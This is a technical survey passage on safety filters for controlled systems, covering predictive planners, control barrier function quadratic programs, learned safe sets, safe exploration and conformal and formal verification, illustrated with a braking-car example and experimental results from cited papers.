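In simulation, a robot arm with four moving joints had to reach a target near a ball and the floor from 400 random starting positions. With no terminal constraint and a 15-step horizon, it hit an obstacle or a joint limit in almost 70% of runs. It never failed when every plan had to end at rest, but its tracking cost was then always more than 30% above the optimum, compared with about 15% to 18% for the new planners at a 45-step horizon. At that horizon, the receding planner failed in under 2% of runs once the learned set had a safety margin above 30%. The larger, learned terminal set improved performance, but requiring plans to end at rest was safer. The software ran only one optimiser iteration per step to keep up with a 5-millisecond control cycle, so plans were not guaranteed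 to meet their constraints.

### A fixed policy as the plan

A filter can avoid searching for a plan by simulating one fixed backup policy. It certifies a state if the simulation reaches a known safe *base set* within a time $T$ without a violation. The implicit safe sets of Ong and colleagues work this way. An optimiser with the same horizon and terminal set would certify at least as many states, because it could also choose the backup policy's actions. For the car, the two certify the same states, since full braking is the best plan. For more complicated systems, a policy designed by hand may return the system to safety from only a small fraction of the states where this is possible.

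In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train the backup policy by reinforcement learning. The policy receives a reward of $\beta^n$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, if it first reaches the base set after $n$ steps without a violation, and nothing if it fails. It therefore learns to arrive safely and then to arrive sooner. Only the base set and its simple controller need a proof of invariance, because the filter simulates the learned policy from each state before relying on it. If the simulation is accurate, a badly trained policy makes the certified set smaller but not unsafe.

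The first test used a simulated vehicle that had to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre and within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. The base set was a small ellipsoid around driving straight along the centre at 5 metres per second. On a grid of about 4.9 million states, the learned policy returned to the base set within 1 second from 33% of the states outside it, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller. The states outside the base set include some from which no policy could have succeeded, so these percentages do not measure how close the learned policy came to the best possible result.

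In a separate test, Yun and colleagues computed the maximal feasible safe set numerically, with the same kind of backward computation that Fisac and colleagues used, and compared it with the learned set on one cross-section. The learned set covered 98.18% of the maximal set there. That cross-section was at 5 metres per second, the speed at the centre of the base set, and coverage could be lower at other speeds. The test also used a longer backup horizon than the 1 second in the main tests, and a longer horizon gives the filter more constraints to check at every step.

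A reference set was available for the vehicle because it has only three state components. A simulated quadrotor has ten, so the test instead used 3,584 states sampled around its intended flight path. The learned policy brought the quadrotor back safely from 84% of them within 2 seconds, compared with 60% for a hand-designed controller. Close to the ceiling, where recovery was hardest, the figures were 69% and 36%. It is unknown how much of the quadrotor's maximal set the recovered states cover.

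All of these simulations use known, deterministic dynamics, so the certified sets don't account for model error. For the car, designers could account for it by simulating the weakest brake, which is always the worst case. When disturbances can change at every step, a few simulated runs can't cover every case, and the filter again needs a tube that contains every possible trajectory.

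## Sets defined by barrier functions, and when no safe action can be found

A planning filter plans many steps ahead every time it acts, and for the chain of eight masses this took longer than the time available to the controller. Designers can do much of this computation in advance by choosing a function of the state that measures the remaining safety margin. The filter then only has to check how fast the agent's action would reduce that margin.

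### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

A *control barrier function* is a differentiable function $h$ of the state such that, wherever $h(x) \ge 0$, some admissible action $u$ satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -r\,h(x).$$

Here $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate of change of $h$ under the action $u$, and $r$ is a positive number that the designers choose. Many papers replace $r\,h$ with a more general increasing function of $h$. Positive values of $h$ are safe in this literature, the reverse of the convention in the definition of the safe state set. The condition allows $h$ to decrease quickly when it is large, but not to decrease at all when it is zero. If the controller always meets the condition, $h$ stays at or above $h(x_0)e^{-rt}$ and never becomes negative.

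For many machines the dynamics have the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, so $\dot h$ is linear in the action. The filter then solves

$$\min_{u \in U}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{agent}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \ge -r\,h(x).$$

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and it is small enough to solve at every control step. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed it for use in cars and put the safety condition and a performance objective in the same program.

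For the car, we can use the safety value function from the game against the disturbance, $h = p - v^2/8$, as the barrier function. Pressing the brake by a fraction $\beta$ gives $\dot h = v(b\beta/4 - 1)$, and the worst case is $b = 4$. At 60 metres and 20 metres per second, $h$ is 10 metres, so with $r = 1$ per second it may fall by at most 10 metres per second. Coasting would make it fall by 20 metres per second, so if the agent tries to coast, the filter presses the brake halfway. At the same speed, the agent may coast at 70 metres, and the filter brakes fully at 50 metres. A smaller $r$ makes the filter act earlier. With $r = 0.5$ per second, it would press the brake by three quarters at 60 metres.

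### What the brakes have to deliver

The set where $h \ge 0$ is a feasible safe set if it lies inside the safe state set, the program has a solution at every state in the set, and the resulting controller is regular enough for the system's trajectories to be well defined. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a version for systems with disturbances and limited inputs. A robust barrier function guarantees that its set is robust controlled invariant, and under additional conditions every differentiable function that describes such a set is a robust barrier function.

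The car's distance from the wall, $h = p$, does not work as a barrier function because its rate of change, $-v$, does not contain the braking command. At 15 metres and 20 metres per second, the condition with $r = 1$ is $-20 \ge -15$, which no action can make true. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that even unlimited actuation would not help in such a case.

*High-order* barrier functions solve this by adding derivatives of the constraint until the action appears. For the car this leads to $h = p - kv$, where $k$ is a time in seconds. If the car decelerates at a rate $D$, then $\dot h = -v + kD$, so on the boundary the car must decelerate at a rate of at least $v/k$. With $k = 1$, a car at 20 metres per second would have to brake at 20 metres per second squared. With $k = 5$ it needs only 4, which the weakest brake can deliver, but the filter then keeps the car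 at least 100 metres from the wall at that speed, twice as far as necessary. The function $p - v^2/8$ avoids this extra distance because it requires a deceleration of 4 on the boundary at every speed.

If designers ignore actuator limits, too many functions qualify as barrier functions. For example, $p - v^2/100$ qualifies if the brake is assumed to have no maximum, even though its boundary requires a deceleration of 50. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns barrier functions from recorded data, notes that the formal guarantees of these quadratic programs generally assume unbounded actuation. Including the limits makes design harder. According to *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), verifying that a function is a barrier function is notoriously difficult for nonlinear systems with tight input bounds.

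Suppose the designers learn that the car's brake might be as weak as 3, but they keep $h = p - v^2/8$. At the boundary, full braking guarantees only $\dot h = -v/4$, so the program has no solution there. Raising $r$ does not help, because $r\,h$ is zero at the boundary. Further from the wall, the program still has solutions. At 55 metres and 20 metres per second, $h$ is 5 and full braking just meets the condition with $r = 1$. But a brake of 3 needs 66.7 metres to stop the car from that speed, so the car may hit the wall even though the program had a solution. The designers have to change the function to $p - v^2/6$.

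Constraints can also conflict, as with the wall and the hot brakes. If the wall requires a deceleration of at least 3.5 and the brakes allow at most 2.5, the program has no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for linear systems with known dynamics in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Constraints that depend on the action through the same quantity, such as the car's deceleration, each set a lower or an upper limit on it. When there is only one such quantity, the program has a solution exactly when the highest lower limit does not exceed the lowest upper limit, including the actuator's own limits. For a region with flat sides, a linear program can certify that a solution exists at every state at once. The method also identifies conflicts that no choice of $r$ can remove.

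When the solver returns no answer, an engineer needs to know whether the actuators are too weak or the software has failed. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) provides a direct test for a single linear safety constraint with separate limits on each actuator. In principle, such a test only needs to set each actuator to whichever limit raises $\dot h$ the most. If the constraint still fails, no action within the limits can satisfy it.

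Adding a *slack variable* $\delta \ge 0$ is a common way to make sure that the solver always returns a solution. The program then requires only $\dot h \ge -r\,h - \delta$, and a penalty $\lambda\delta^2$ is added to its objective. At the boundary with the brake of 3, the car at 20 metres per second would brake fully, with $\delta = 5$. Full braking is the best available action, but $h$ may become negative immediately afterwards. A quadratic penalty also makes the filter relax the constraint slightly when the constraint could be met in full. At 60 metres, where half braking is enough, $\lambda = 1$ gives a pedal position of 0.499, and $\lambda = 0.01$ gives 0.4.

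In the experiments with *V-OCBF*, the slack stayed close to zero. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) relaxes only the barrier conditions and keeps the input limits exact. Its program was feasible at all 74,590 control steps of a racing evaluation. But because the program can relax the barrier conditions, feasibility does not mean they held at every step, and the paper describes the safety of the state as approximate.

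### Uncertainty that grows with the action

With an uncertain model, the action must meet the barrier condition for every rate of change that the model allows. For the car, this means using $b = 4$. For a Gaussian process, the worst case is harder to find, because the model's uncertainty may be much larger for some actions than for others. For example, if an agent has only accelerated, its data contain little information about the brakes.

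Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, learn the error in the nominal model's prediction of $\dot h$. This is a single number for each state and action, so it is easier to learn than the full dynamics. They choose a kernel for which the predicted error $\mu$ is linear in the action and its variance $\sigma^2$ is quadratic. If $\dot h_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal prediction and $z$ is the number of standard deviations that the designers allow for, the condition becomes

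$$\dot h_{\text{nom}}(x,u) + \mu(x,u) - z\,\sigma(x,u) \ge -r\,h(x).$$

If $\sigma$ did not depend on $u$, this would be the same quadratic program with a stricter limit. Since $\sigma^2$ is quadratic in $u$, $z\sigma$ is the length of a vector that depends linearly on $u$, and the condition has the form

$$\lVert Qu + q \rVert \le w^\top u + c.$$

The right-hand side is how much the action is expected to exceed the requirement by, and the left-hand side is the allowance for error. A problem with constraints of this form is a *second-order cone program*. It is still convex, and solving it took about 7 milliseconds per step on a laptop in their simulation.

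The program has no solution if the allowance is larger than the right-hand side for every action. To test for this, Castañeda and colleagues compare how fast the two sides grow as the action gets stronger. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $F = Q^\top Q - ww^\top$.

- If $\lambda < 0$, there is a direction in which the expected benefit grows faster than the allowance, so a strong enough action in that direction satisfies the condition.
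- If $\lambda > 0$, the allowance grows faster in every direction, and only a moderate action can work. One exists exactly when two inequalities hold: $(c, w)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (c, w) \ge z^2$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix in $\sigma^2 = (1,u)^\top\Sigma\,(1,u)$, and $w^\top u_1 + c \ge 0$ for the action $u_1 = -F^{-1}(Q^\top q - cw)$.
- If $\lambda = 0$, the first inequality must hold and the expected excess must be positive at the action with the smallest allowance.

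Suppose the model estimates the car's brake as 6 with a standard deviation $s$, and $z$ is 2. If $s$ is 1, the guaranteed deceleration is 4, as before. If $s$ is 3.5, the band extends from −1 to 13, which includes brakes that speed the car up. Pressing the pedal then makes the worst case worse, and $\lambda$ is positive. If $s$ is 1.5, the guaranteed deceleration is 3 and $\lambda$ is negative, so a solution exists according to the test. At the boundary of $p - v^2/8$, however, that solution is to press the pedal to 133%. The theorem assumes unlimited inputs, so with real actuators a negative $\lambda$ does not guarantee that a safe action is available.

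Their simulation used a cruise controller that aimed for 24 metres per second behind a car driving at 14. The gap in metres had to be at least 1.8 times the controlled car's speed. The nominal model had half the true mass and half the true rolling resistance, and a filter based on it violated the constraint after about 7 seconds. After seven learning runs and 189 data points, the cone program had a solution throughout the run and kept the required gap. The first learning run continued until the car violated the constraint, and each later one ended if the program became infeasible. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real car would still be moving when its filter could no longer find a solution.

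### Testing the brakes before they are needed

In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the controller collects the missing data before it needs them. When $\lambda$ rises to a threshold slightly below zero, the controller briefly acts in the direction that most reliably increases $h$ and records the effect. This reduces the uncertainty about that direction, so $\lambda$ falls again. In the cruise control example, the car occasionally taps its brakes while the car in front is still far away.

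This controller started with no data and kept the gap, though its brake tests made the ride worse. A controller that took measurements at regular intervals but never tested the brakes failed, because its program became infeasible when it needed to slow down. When the controller started with braking data, it kept the gap without any tests. The comparison shows that the amount of data matters less than whether the data include the safe action.

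Under the accompanying theorem, the set where $h \ge 0$ is invariant with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is now the accepted risk. The theorem requires that $h$ is a barrier function for the real system, that $\lambda$ is negative at the start, and that the action always affects $\dot h$. The proof also requires that test actions can be as strong as necessary. A car with a limited brake might need several tests to learn as much, or might be unable to learn enough in time.

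*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) limits the inputs, and its model can start with no knowledge of the dynamics. Its filter requires the lowest plausible value of $\dot h$ to meet the barrier condition with a small margin. When no action can do this, the controller picks the action with the highest plausible value of $\dot h$, measures the result and updates the model. The filter can then use that action if it worked; otherwise, the controller rules it out and tries another.

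The exploration has to finish before the system reaches the boundary. Capone and colleagues assume that at every state some admissible action would exceed the barrier condition by at least $\varepsilon$, and they bound the number $N$ of measurements that the controller needs to find suitable actions. The time between measurements must then be shorter than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{r\,L_h\,L_{\dot x}\,N},$$

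where $L_h$ bounds how steeply $h$ changes with the state and $L_{\dot x}$ bounds how fast the state changes. (The theorem as printed has the inequality the other way round, although its explanation calls for a high sampling frequency.) With $\varepsilon = r = L_h = 1$, a top rate of 20 and 1,000 measurements, this is 50 microseconds. The bound is a worst case. In simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter, the method kept the system safe without any initial data.

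This result depends on the designers supplying a valid $h$, which takes knowledge of the dynamics when inputs are limited. For the car, $p - v^2/8$ is a barrier function only if the brake can produce a deceleration of at least 4, so a designer who knows that this $h$ is valid already knows a lower bound on the car's braking ability. The result may therefore be less at odds than it seems with the argument of Yang and colleagues that safe exploration is almost impossible without a model.

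### Choosing the function so that a safe action exists

Some researchers instead adjust the function until the program has a solution everywhere. They often use a *safety index* $\phi$, which is a barrier function with its sign reversed, so that $\phi \le 0$ is safe. They start with the constraint, add a term for the speed of approach, and leave a few parameters free. In the car's index, $kv - p$, the free parameter is $k$. If $k$ is too small, the brake cannot slow the car as quickly as required, and if it is too large, the car has to stay farther from the wall than necessary.

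Wei, Kang and colleagues, in *Persistently Feasible Robust Safe Control by Safety Index Synthesis*, tune the parameters with an evolutionary algorithm. It tries many combinations and favours those that give the largest share of sampled states an action that works for every possible model. If the samples are close enough together and each meets the condition by a large enough margin, all the states between them meet it too.

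One test of the method used a simulated two-joint robot arm next to a wall, with the mass of the second link uncertain, between 0.1 and 1.9. A hand-tuned index left many states without a safe action, while the synthesised one left none among 250,000 samples. The search can fail to find a suitable index even if one exists.

The shape of the uncertainty set also mattered. Fitting a Gaussian to sampled models gives an ellipsoid, which leads to a second-order cone program. But the mass enters the arm's dynamics through a matrix inverse, so the errors were not Gaussian. Even the 99.7% ellipsoid missed some of the sampled models, and still allowed fewer actions than a polytope drawn around the samples. In one test, which started outside the set $\phi \le 0$ but in front of the wall, the controller with a 95% ellipsoid violated the constraint and the one with the polytope did not. On a simulated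 Segway with Gaussian errors, both versions were safe. A third version, with one fixed bound for the effect of all errors, was so conservative that the Segway never moved.

Wei and colleagues also consider the case where the real error exceeds the modelled one. The state may then leave the set $\phi \le 0$, but it stays in a larger set whose size depends on the excess error. With a mass of 3.0, well outside the modelled range, the arm's index reached 1.51, and the theoretical limit was 8.75. This guarantee is much weaker, because the larger set can extend beyond the wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) has a similar result for disturbances.

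Zhao, He and Liu (2023), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, choose the training data and the index together. They place a grid over the state space and, at each grid point, look for an action that clearly slows the approach to the obstacle. They train a Gaussian process on the recorded outcomes, so it is accurate for at least one such action near every state. They then calculate a lower limit for $k$ from these outcomes, the grid spacing and the model's error bound. If $k$ is above that limit, then with a chosen probability, every state has an admissible action that the filter can verify as safe.

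For a two-joint arm, the procedure needed 2,516 samples and gave $k = 2.54$. With this value, every state the researchers checked had a safe action, whereas with $k = 0.1$ many states had none. So few samples were enough because the joints moved at no more than 0.1 radians per second, so the range of speeds was barely wider than one grid step. At speeds up to 2 radians per second, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment, the same grid spacing would require more than 300,000 samples. The samples also have to include states close to the wall, so the procedure requires a safe way to collect them.

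Zhao and colleagues also tested their filter on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to avoid hazards. An exact Gaussian process was too slow for these harder tasks, so they used a deep approximation of one. The error bound does not hold for the approximation, so the evidence for the filter's safety in these tasks is experimental. With the filter, an agent trained with the PPO algorithm committed about 1% as many violations as without it and earned comparable rewards. Two algorithms that try to learn safe behaviour through a cost limit still committed violations when the limit was set to zero.

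More recent work applies the same idea to other kinds of learned models. *Whole-Body Safe Control of Robotic Systems with Koopman Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses a neural network to describe a robot's state with new variables whose dynamics are approximately linear. It then tunes the safety index against the worst states it can find, so that the safety condition remains solvable within the input limits, but this search can miss a bad state. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) aim for a guarantee that is not probabilistic. They build the barrier function from a piecewise-linear neural network and combine sampled one-step transitions with a bound on how quickly the dynamics can change between samples. The guarantee depends on that bound being correct.

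## Sets estimated by neural networks

Tuning a safety index works when the designer knows the rough shape of the safe set, and a grid works when the state has few components. Neither condition holds for a robot that perceives its surroundings through dozens of laser readings. In such cases, researchers train a neural network to approximate the safety value function from sampled states. For a drone with twelve state components, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 70,000 parameters, while a grid would have $10^{24}$ values.

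In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) choose between methods based on the state's dimension and whether the dynamics are known. When the state has few dimensions and the dynamics are known, they find that a grid-based method comes closest to the maximal feasible safe set. When the state has many dimensions, they prefer learning because it needs less manual tuning. If the dynamics are known, a network can learn to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. If the system is a black box, reinforcement learning is the natural choice because it needs only observed transitions.

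A set learned by a neural network is only an estimate. The network may be accurate at a million sampled states and wrong somewhere between them, and training does not show where the errors are.

### Two kinds of error

The car with a known braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If a network puts the boundary at 32 metres, a car that starts braking there hits the wall at 4 metres per second. This is the *dangerous error*, in which the network marks an infeasible state as feasible. If the network puts the boundary at 40 metres, the car brakes 6.7 metres earlier than it has to. This is the *wasteful error*, in which the network marks a feasible state as infeasible.

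Ordinary training uses a squared error, which penalises a one-metre overestimate and a one-metre underestimate equally. Any preference for caution has to come from the training target, the threshold that separates feasible from infeasible states, or a check after training.

### Learning the worst violation

The method of Yu and colleagues, *reachability constrained reinforcement learning*, trains a network to predict the worst constraint value $h$ that the current policy $\pi$ will ever reach. Positive values are violations. The worst value from now on is either the present one or the worst one from the next state $x'$ onwards, so

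$$V^\pi(x) = \max\{h(x),\, V^\pi(x')\}.$$

The car starts 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second and brakes fully. If it can pass through the wall, $h$ takes the values −20, −10.75, −3, 3.25, 8, 11.25, 13 and 13.3 at half-second steps. The recursion carries the largest value, 13.3, back to the first state.

This recursion lets the learner train on single transitions instead of whole trajectories. For each transition, it computes the right-hand side using the network's current estimate at $x'$ and adjusts the network towards the result. But if the network underestimates the danger at one state, these updates can spread the error to every state from which the policy leads there.

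The recursion also has too many solutions. A car parked 5 metres from the wall stays where it is, so its value must satisfy $V = \max\{-5, V\}$. The right answer is −5, but 100 satisfies the equation just as well, and a network that starts at 100 has no reason to move. Yu and colleagues therefore train on a discounted version,

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,h(x) + \gamma \max\{h(x),\, V(x')\}.$$

Now −5 is the only solution for the parked car. Each exact update multiplies the value's distance from −5 by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a starting value of 100, the value turns negative after 303 updates.

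Discounting can cause an unsafe state to be marked as feasible. The right-hand side averages $h(x)$ with a maximum that is never smaller than $h(x)$, so the discounted value can't exceed the true one. For example, a car 33 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second can't quite stop in time. With full braking, it hits the wall at 2 metres per second, and its true value is 0.33. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and half-second steps, the discounted value is −0.57, so the state is marked as feasible even if training is perfect. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value is 0.24 and the state is correctly marked as infeasible, but the parked car then needs about 3,000 updates instead of 303.

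*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Yang and colleagues, uses the quantity $G$ from the example of the robot on the slope, but defines it for one fixed policy as $F^\pi(x) = \gamma^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the policy first violates a constraint. Discounting does not move the set's boundary here, because $\gamma^N$ is zero only if the policy never violates a constraint.

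A network's output is never exactly zero, however, so the neural version accepts any state with a value below 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this admits states whose violations are 230 or more steps away, just as a cost budget of 0.1 does. For example, it accepts a car 12 metres from the wall, rolling at 0.1 metres per second under a policy that never brakes, although the car will crash after 240 half-second steps. Yang and colleagues note that the threshold is valid if a policy that can avoid violations for some finite number of steps can avoid them forever. Lowering the threshold admits fewer infeasible states, but it also rejects more feasible ones because the network gives them small positive values.

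### Improving the policy and the set in turn

Both functions describe the feasible set of the current policy, and a better policy could have a larger one. Training therefore has to improve the policy as well as the estimate.

Yu and colleagues do this with a weight $\lambda(x)$ that a further network learns for each state. The policy minimises

$$-Q(x,u) + \lambda(x)\,Q_h(x,u),$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward after action $u$ and $Q_h$ the predicted worst violation. The weight rises where the policy is heading for a violation and falls where it is not. At a doomed state no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the weight would grow without limit, and the algorithm caps it. The reward then hardly matters at that state, and the policy learns to keep the violation small.

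The value networks learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the weights slowest, so each learns while the slower ones stay nearly fixed. By a convergence theorem, the policy reaches a local optimum. If the starting states cover the maximal feasible safe set, any policy that meets the constraints from every starting state has that whole set as its feasible set. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions may be too strict for practice.

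Feasible policy iteration has no weights to balance. Each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the reward that the current policy will collect.
2. Compute $F^\pi$, and with it the region where the policy is safe.
3. Change the policy. Inside the region, it maximises reward among actions that keep the state in the region. Outside, it minimises $F^\pi$ at the next state, which puts off the violation for as long as possible.

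The first policy always presses the car's brake halfway. With 31 metres left and a speed of 15 metres per second, the car crashes under this policy. Half a second of full braking would leave 24.25 metres and slow the car to 12 metres per second, and half braking could then stop it in 24 metres. In the next round, the policy therefore brakes fully at the original state, and that state is added to the region.

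The region never loses a state, because inside it the new policy may choose only actions that stay there. After $k$ rounds, the largest error in $F$ is at most $\gamma^k$ times its initial size. With exact tables, the method therefore makes only the wasteful error and reduces it towards zero. The proof covers finite, deterministic systems, and neither error has a bound once networks replace the tables.

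### Results from 2022 to 2025

Yu and colleagues first tested their method on a point mass with two state components, whose true maximal set could be computed on a grid. In a plot, the learned set closely matched the true one, while a set based on a barrier function was smaller. They then had a simulated quadrotor follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. In five runs, the final policy followed the circle within these limits and never violated them. A policy trained with a hand-designed barrier function was also safe, but the quadrotor only flew horizontally.

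On Safety Gym, with up to 112 sensor readings as input, the method satisfied the constraints best among the algorithms compared. With inputs this large, the learned sets could not be checked on a grid. Violations were more frequent early in training, because the policy explores the edge of a set that it has not yet learned. These violations are acceptable in a simulator, but they rule out training this way on a machine that must not fail.

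Yang and colleagues tested the neural version of feasible policy iteration from a grid of starting states from which an optimal controller could stay safe. It violated no constraints in car following, lane keeping, pendulum or quadrotor tasks, in any of three training runs per task. CPO, an algorithm that limits an expected cost, failed from every starting state in lane keeping, and a barrier-function method failed from 31% of the starting states in the quadrotor task. The learned feasible regions grew during training and approached the maximal ones.

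The percentages are consistent with grids of only 15 to 24 starting states per task. If the starting states had been drawn at random, 45 quadrotor runs without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of about 6%.

### Updates that lower risk and raise reward together

Hao and colleagues extended the function $\gamma^N$ in November 2026. Their *constraint aggregation function* replaces the yes-or-no record of a violation with a number $s(x)$ between 0 and 1 that grows with the size of the violation:

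$$F^\pi(x) = s(x) + \gamma\,(1 - s(x))\;\mathbb{E}\left[F^\pi(x')\right].$$

With exact values, $F^\pi$ is still zero precisely on the policy's feasible set. The graded signal gives the learner more information because it distinguishes minor constraint violations from severe ones. The practical implementation uses a smooth approximation of $s$ that is slightly positive even at safe states, so this method also needs a threshold.

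The second change is to the policy update. The direction in parameter space that raises the reward fastest often conflicts with the one that lowers the risk fastest. For a policy with two parameters, let the reward direction be $(10, 0)$ and the risk-reducing direction be $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Their sum, $(9.4, 0.8)$, raises both the reward and the risk. The algorithm, *cone-constrained policy optimisation* (CCPO), removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves $(6.4, 4.8)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, and then weights them so that both contribute equally. The result, about $(0.58, 1.16)$, raises the reward and lowers the risk.

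Hao and colleagues prove that every such update raises the expected reward and lowers the expected risk if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. But the expected risk is an average over starting states, so the risk can rise at some states while the average falls. Exact feasible policy iteration is attractive because it never loses a safe state. This theorem does not guarantee that, and it does not bound either kind of error in the learned set.

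In the emergency-braking test, the learned boundary followed a reference boundary from dense-grid simulations of full braking over most of the state space. The larger deviations were in regions rarely visited during training. From 15 starting states, CCPO always stopped in time, with an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO was also safe, but its cost was 39% above the optimum. Three other algorithms each crashed from at least one starting state.

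The harder tests used four simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation at the end of training, averaged over five runs. Feasible region iteration is an earlier method based on $\gamma^N$, and the last two algorithms rely on expected costs.

| Algorithm | Point robot | Car | Four-legged robot | Race car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
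| CCPO | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Feasible region iteration | 4.8 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| P3O | 17.4 | 12.6 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| CPO | 50.2 | 46.9 | 4.8 | 26.1 |

CCPO is clearly the safest overall, although on the race car it earned only about half the reward of feasible region iteration. But it still violated the constraint in one episode out of 20, which is far from satisfying a hard constraint. Feasible region iteration had good results on three tasks but failed on the race car, so good results on a few tasks are weak evidence of how a method will do on another.

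### Statistical calibration

Testing the learned set and shrinking it until it passes can recover a guarantee. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this with conformal prediction. The designers choose a tolerated share $\varepsilon$ of unsafe states and an acceptable probability $\beta$ that this limit is exceeded. The method then computes a margin $\delta$ and keeps only the states with $V_\theta(x) > \delta$, where $V_\theta$ is the network's estimate. In this paper and the next, positive values are safe. With confidence $1 - \beta$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining set is unsafe.

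Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, explains that the predicted value at a state may differ from the safety that the learned policy achieves from there. This difference needs to be measured, which can be done by simulating from the state. Checking a set fixed in advance takes relatively few simulations. If more than 1% of the set were unsafe, the probability that simulations from 688 random states in it would all pass is below 0.1%. The number of simulations does not depend on the dimension of the state, which is the main attraction of the approach.

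Calibration limits the error of classifying unsafe states as safe, but it also excludes more safe states because the same margin applies everywhere. One such margin, the conformal bound, left the simulated pendulum with an empty set. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts the margin from the whole function. This leaves the function's gradients unchanged, so a barrier-function filter can use the corrected function directly.

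A small share of unsafe states can still cause a crash on every run. If the car needs $v^2/12$ metres to stop but the learned boundary is $v^2/13$, only 0.95% of the learned set is unsafe, counting states up to 100 metres from the wall and up to 20 metres per second. The set therefore meets a requirement that at most 1% of it be unsafe. But the unsafe states lie along the edge, and an agent rewarded for speed drives to the edge. If it always starts braking there, it always hits the wall. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that conformal coverage requires *exchangeability*, roughly that future states come from the same source as the calibration states. An agent that seeks reward can violate this condition because it does not pick its states at random.

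Papers also differ in what their probabilities refer to. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes marginal coverage, which holds on average over all possible calibration samples, from guarantees that hold with a stated confidence for the set actually obtained. A designer with one robot and one calibrated set needs the second kind of guarantee.

If a simulator is wrong, a guarantee calibrated in it may not hold for the real system. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) addresses this by putting conformal error sets around a learned dynamics model and checking whether the system is likely to stay safe for a fixed number of steps. The guarantee accounts for model error but covers only those steps.

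Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues had earlier tried to combine an uncertain model with a learned invariant set in *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning* (2019). Their network learns a function that must not increase at any next state that is likely under the model, so the states where its value is below a given level form an invariant set. During training, they approximate the worst next state by checking only the corners of the uncertainty set. They then test the result at more sampled states and keep the previous controller if it fails. They tried the components on a simulated pendulum and obtained a probabilistic certificate. The certificate requires a model that is well-calibrated with high probability, which they describe as difficult to achieve with most neural networks.

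### Formal verification

A verifier can instead search the entire state space for a counterexample. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, require two properties of a learned function $V_\theta$ and a fixed backup controller $\pi$, with negative values safe again:

$$V_\theta(x) \le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ h(x) \le 0, \qquad V_\theta(x) \le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ V_\theta(f^\pi(x)) \le 0,$$

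where $f^\pi(x)$ is the next state under $\pi$. These are the containment and return conditions, with the choice of action already made. They involve only one step, so $V_\theta$ does not have to equal the true safety value function anywhere. An inaccurate function still certifies a feasible safe set if it has both properties.

The networks are piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear program can search for a violating state. The search either finds one, proves that none exists or stops without an answer. It takes a lot of computation because the problem is NP-hard. Clement and colleagues try to remove violations before they run the verifier. They fit many decision trees to sampled states, use the trees to map the regions where the two properties fail, and retrain the network on states from those regions. The usual method follows gradients to individual counterexamples and can miss whole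 regions. Across five benchmarks, their method shortened certification and generally enlarged the certified set. They also report no constraint violations when their filter ran on a small physical racing car.

Verification rules out the dangerous error only for the system that was verified, a neural network trained to imitate the real car under the backup controller. The theorem assumes that the network and the car agree exactly throughout the certified set, which no learned model will achieve. With a proven bound $e$ on the model's error and a bound $L$ on how steeply $V_\theta$ changes, designers could restore the guarantee by requiring $V_\theta \le -Le$ at the next state instead of $V_\theta \le 0$. This would shrink the certified set, and they would need evidence for $e$. The wasteful error also remains, because the certified set can't be larger than the feasible set of the chosen backup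 controller.

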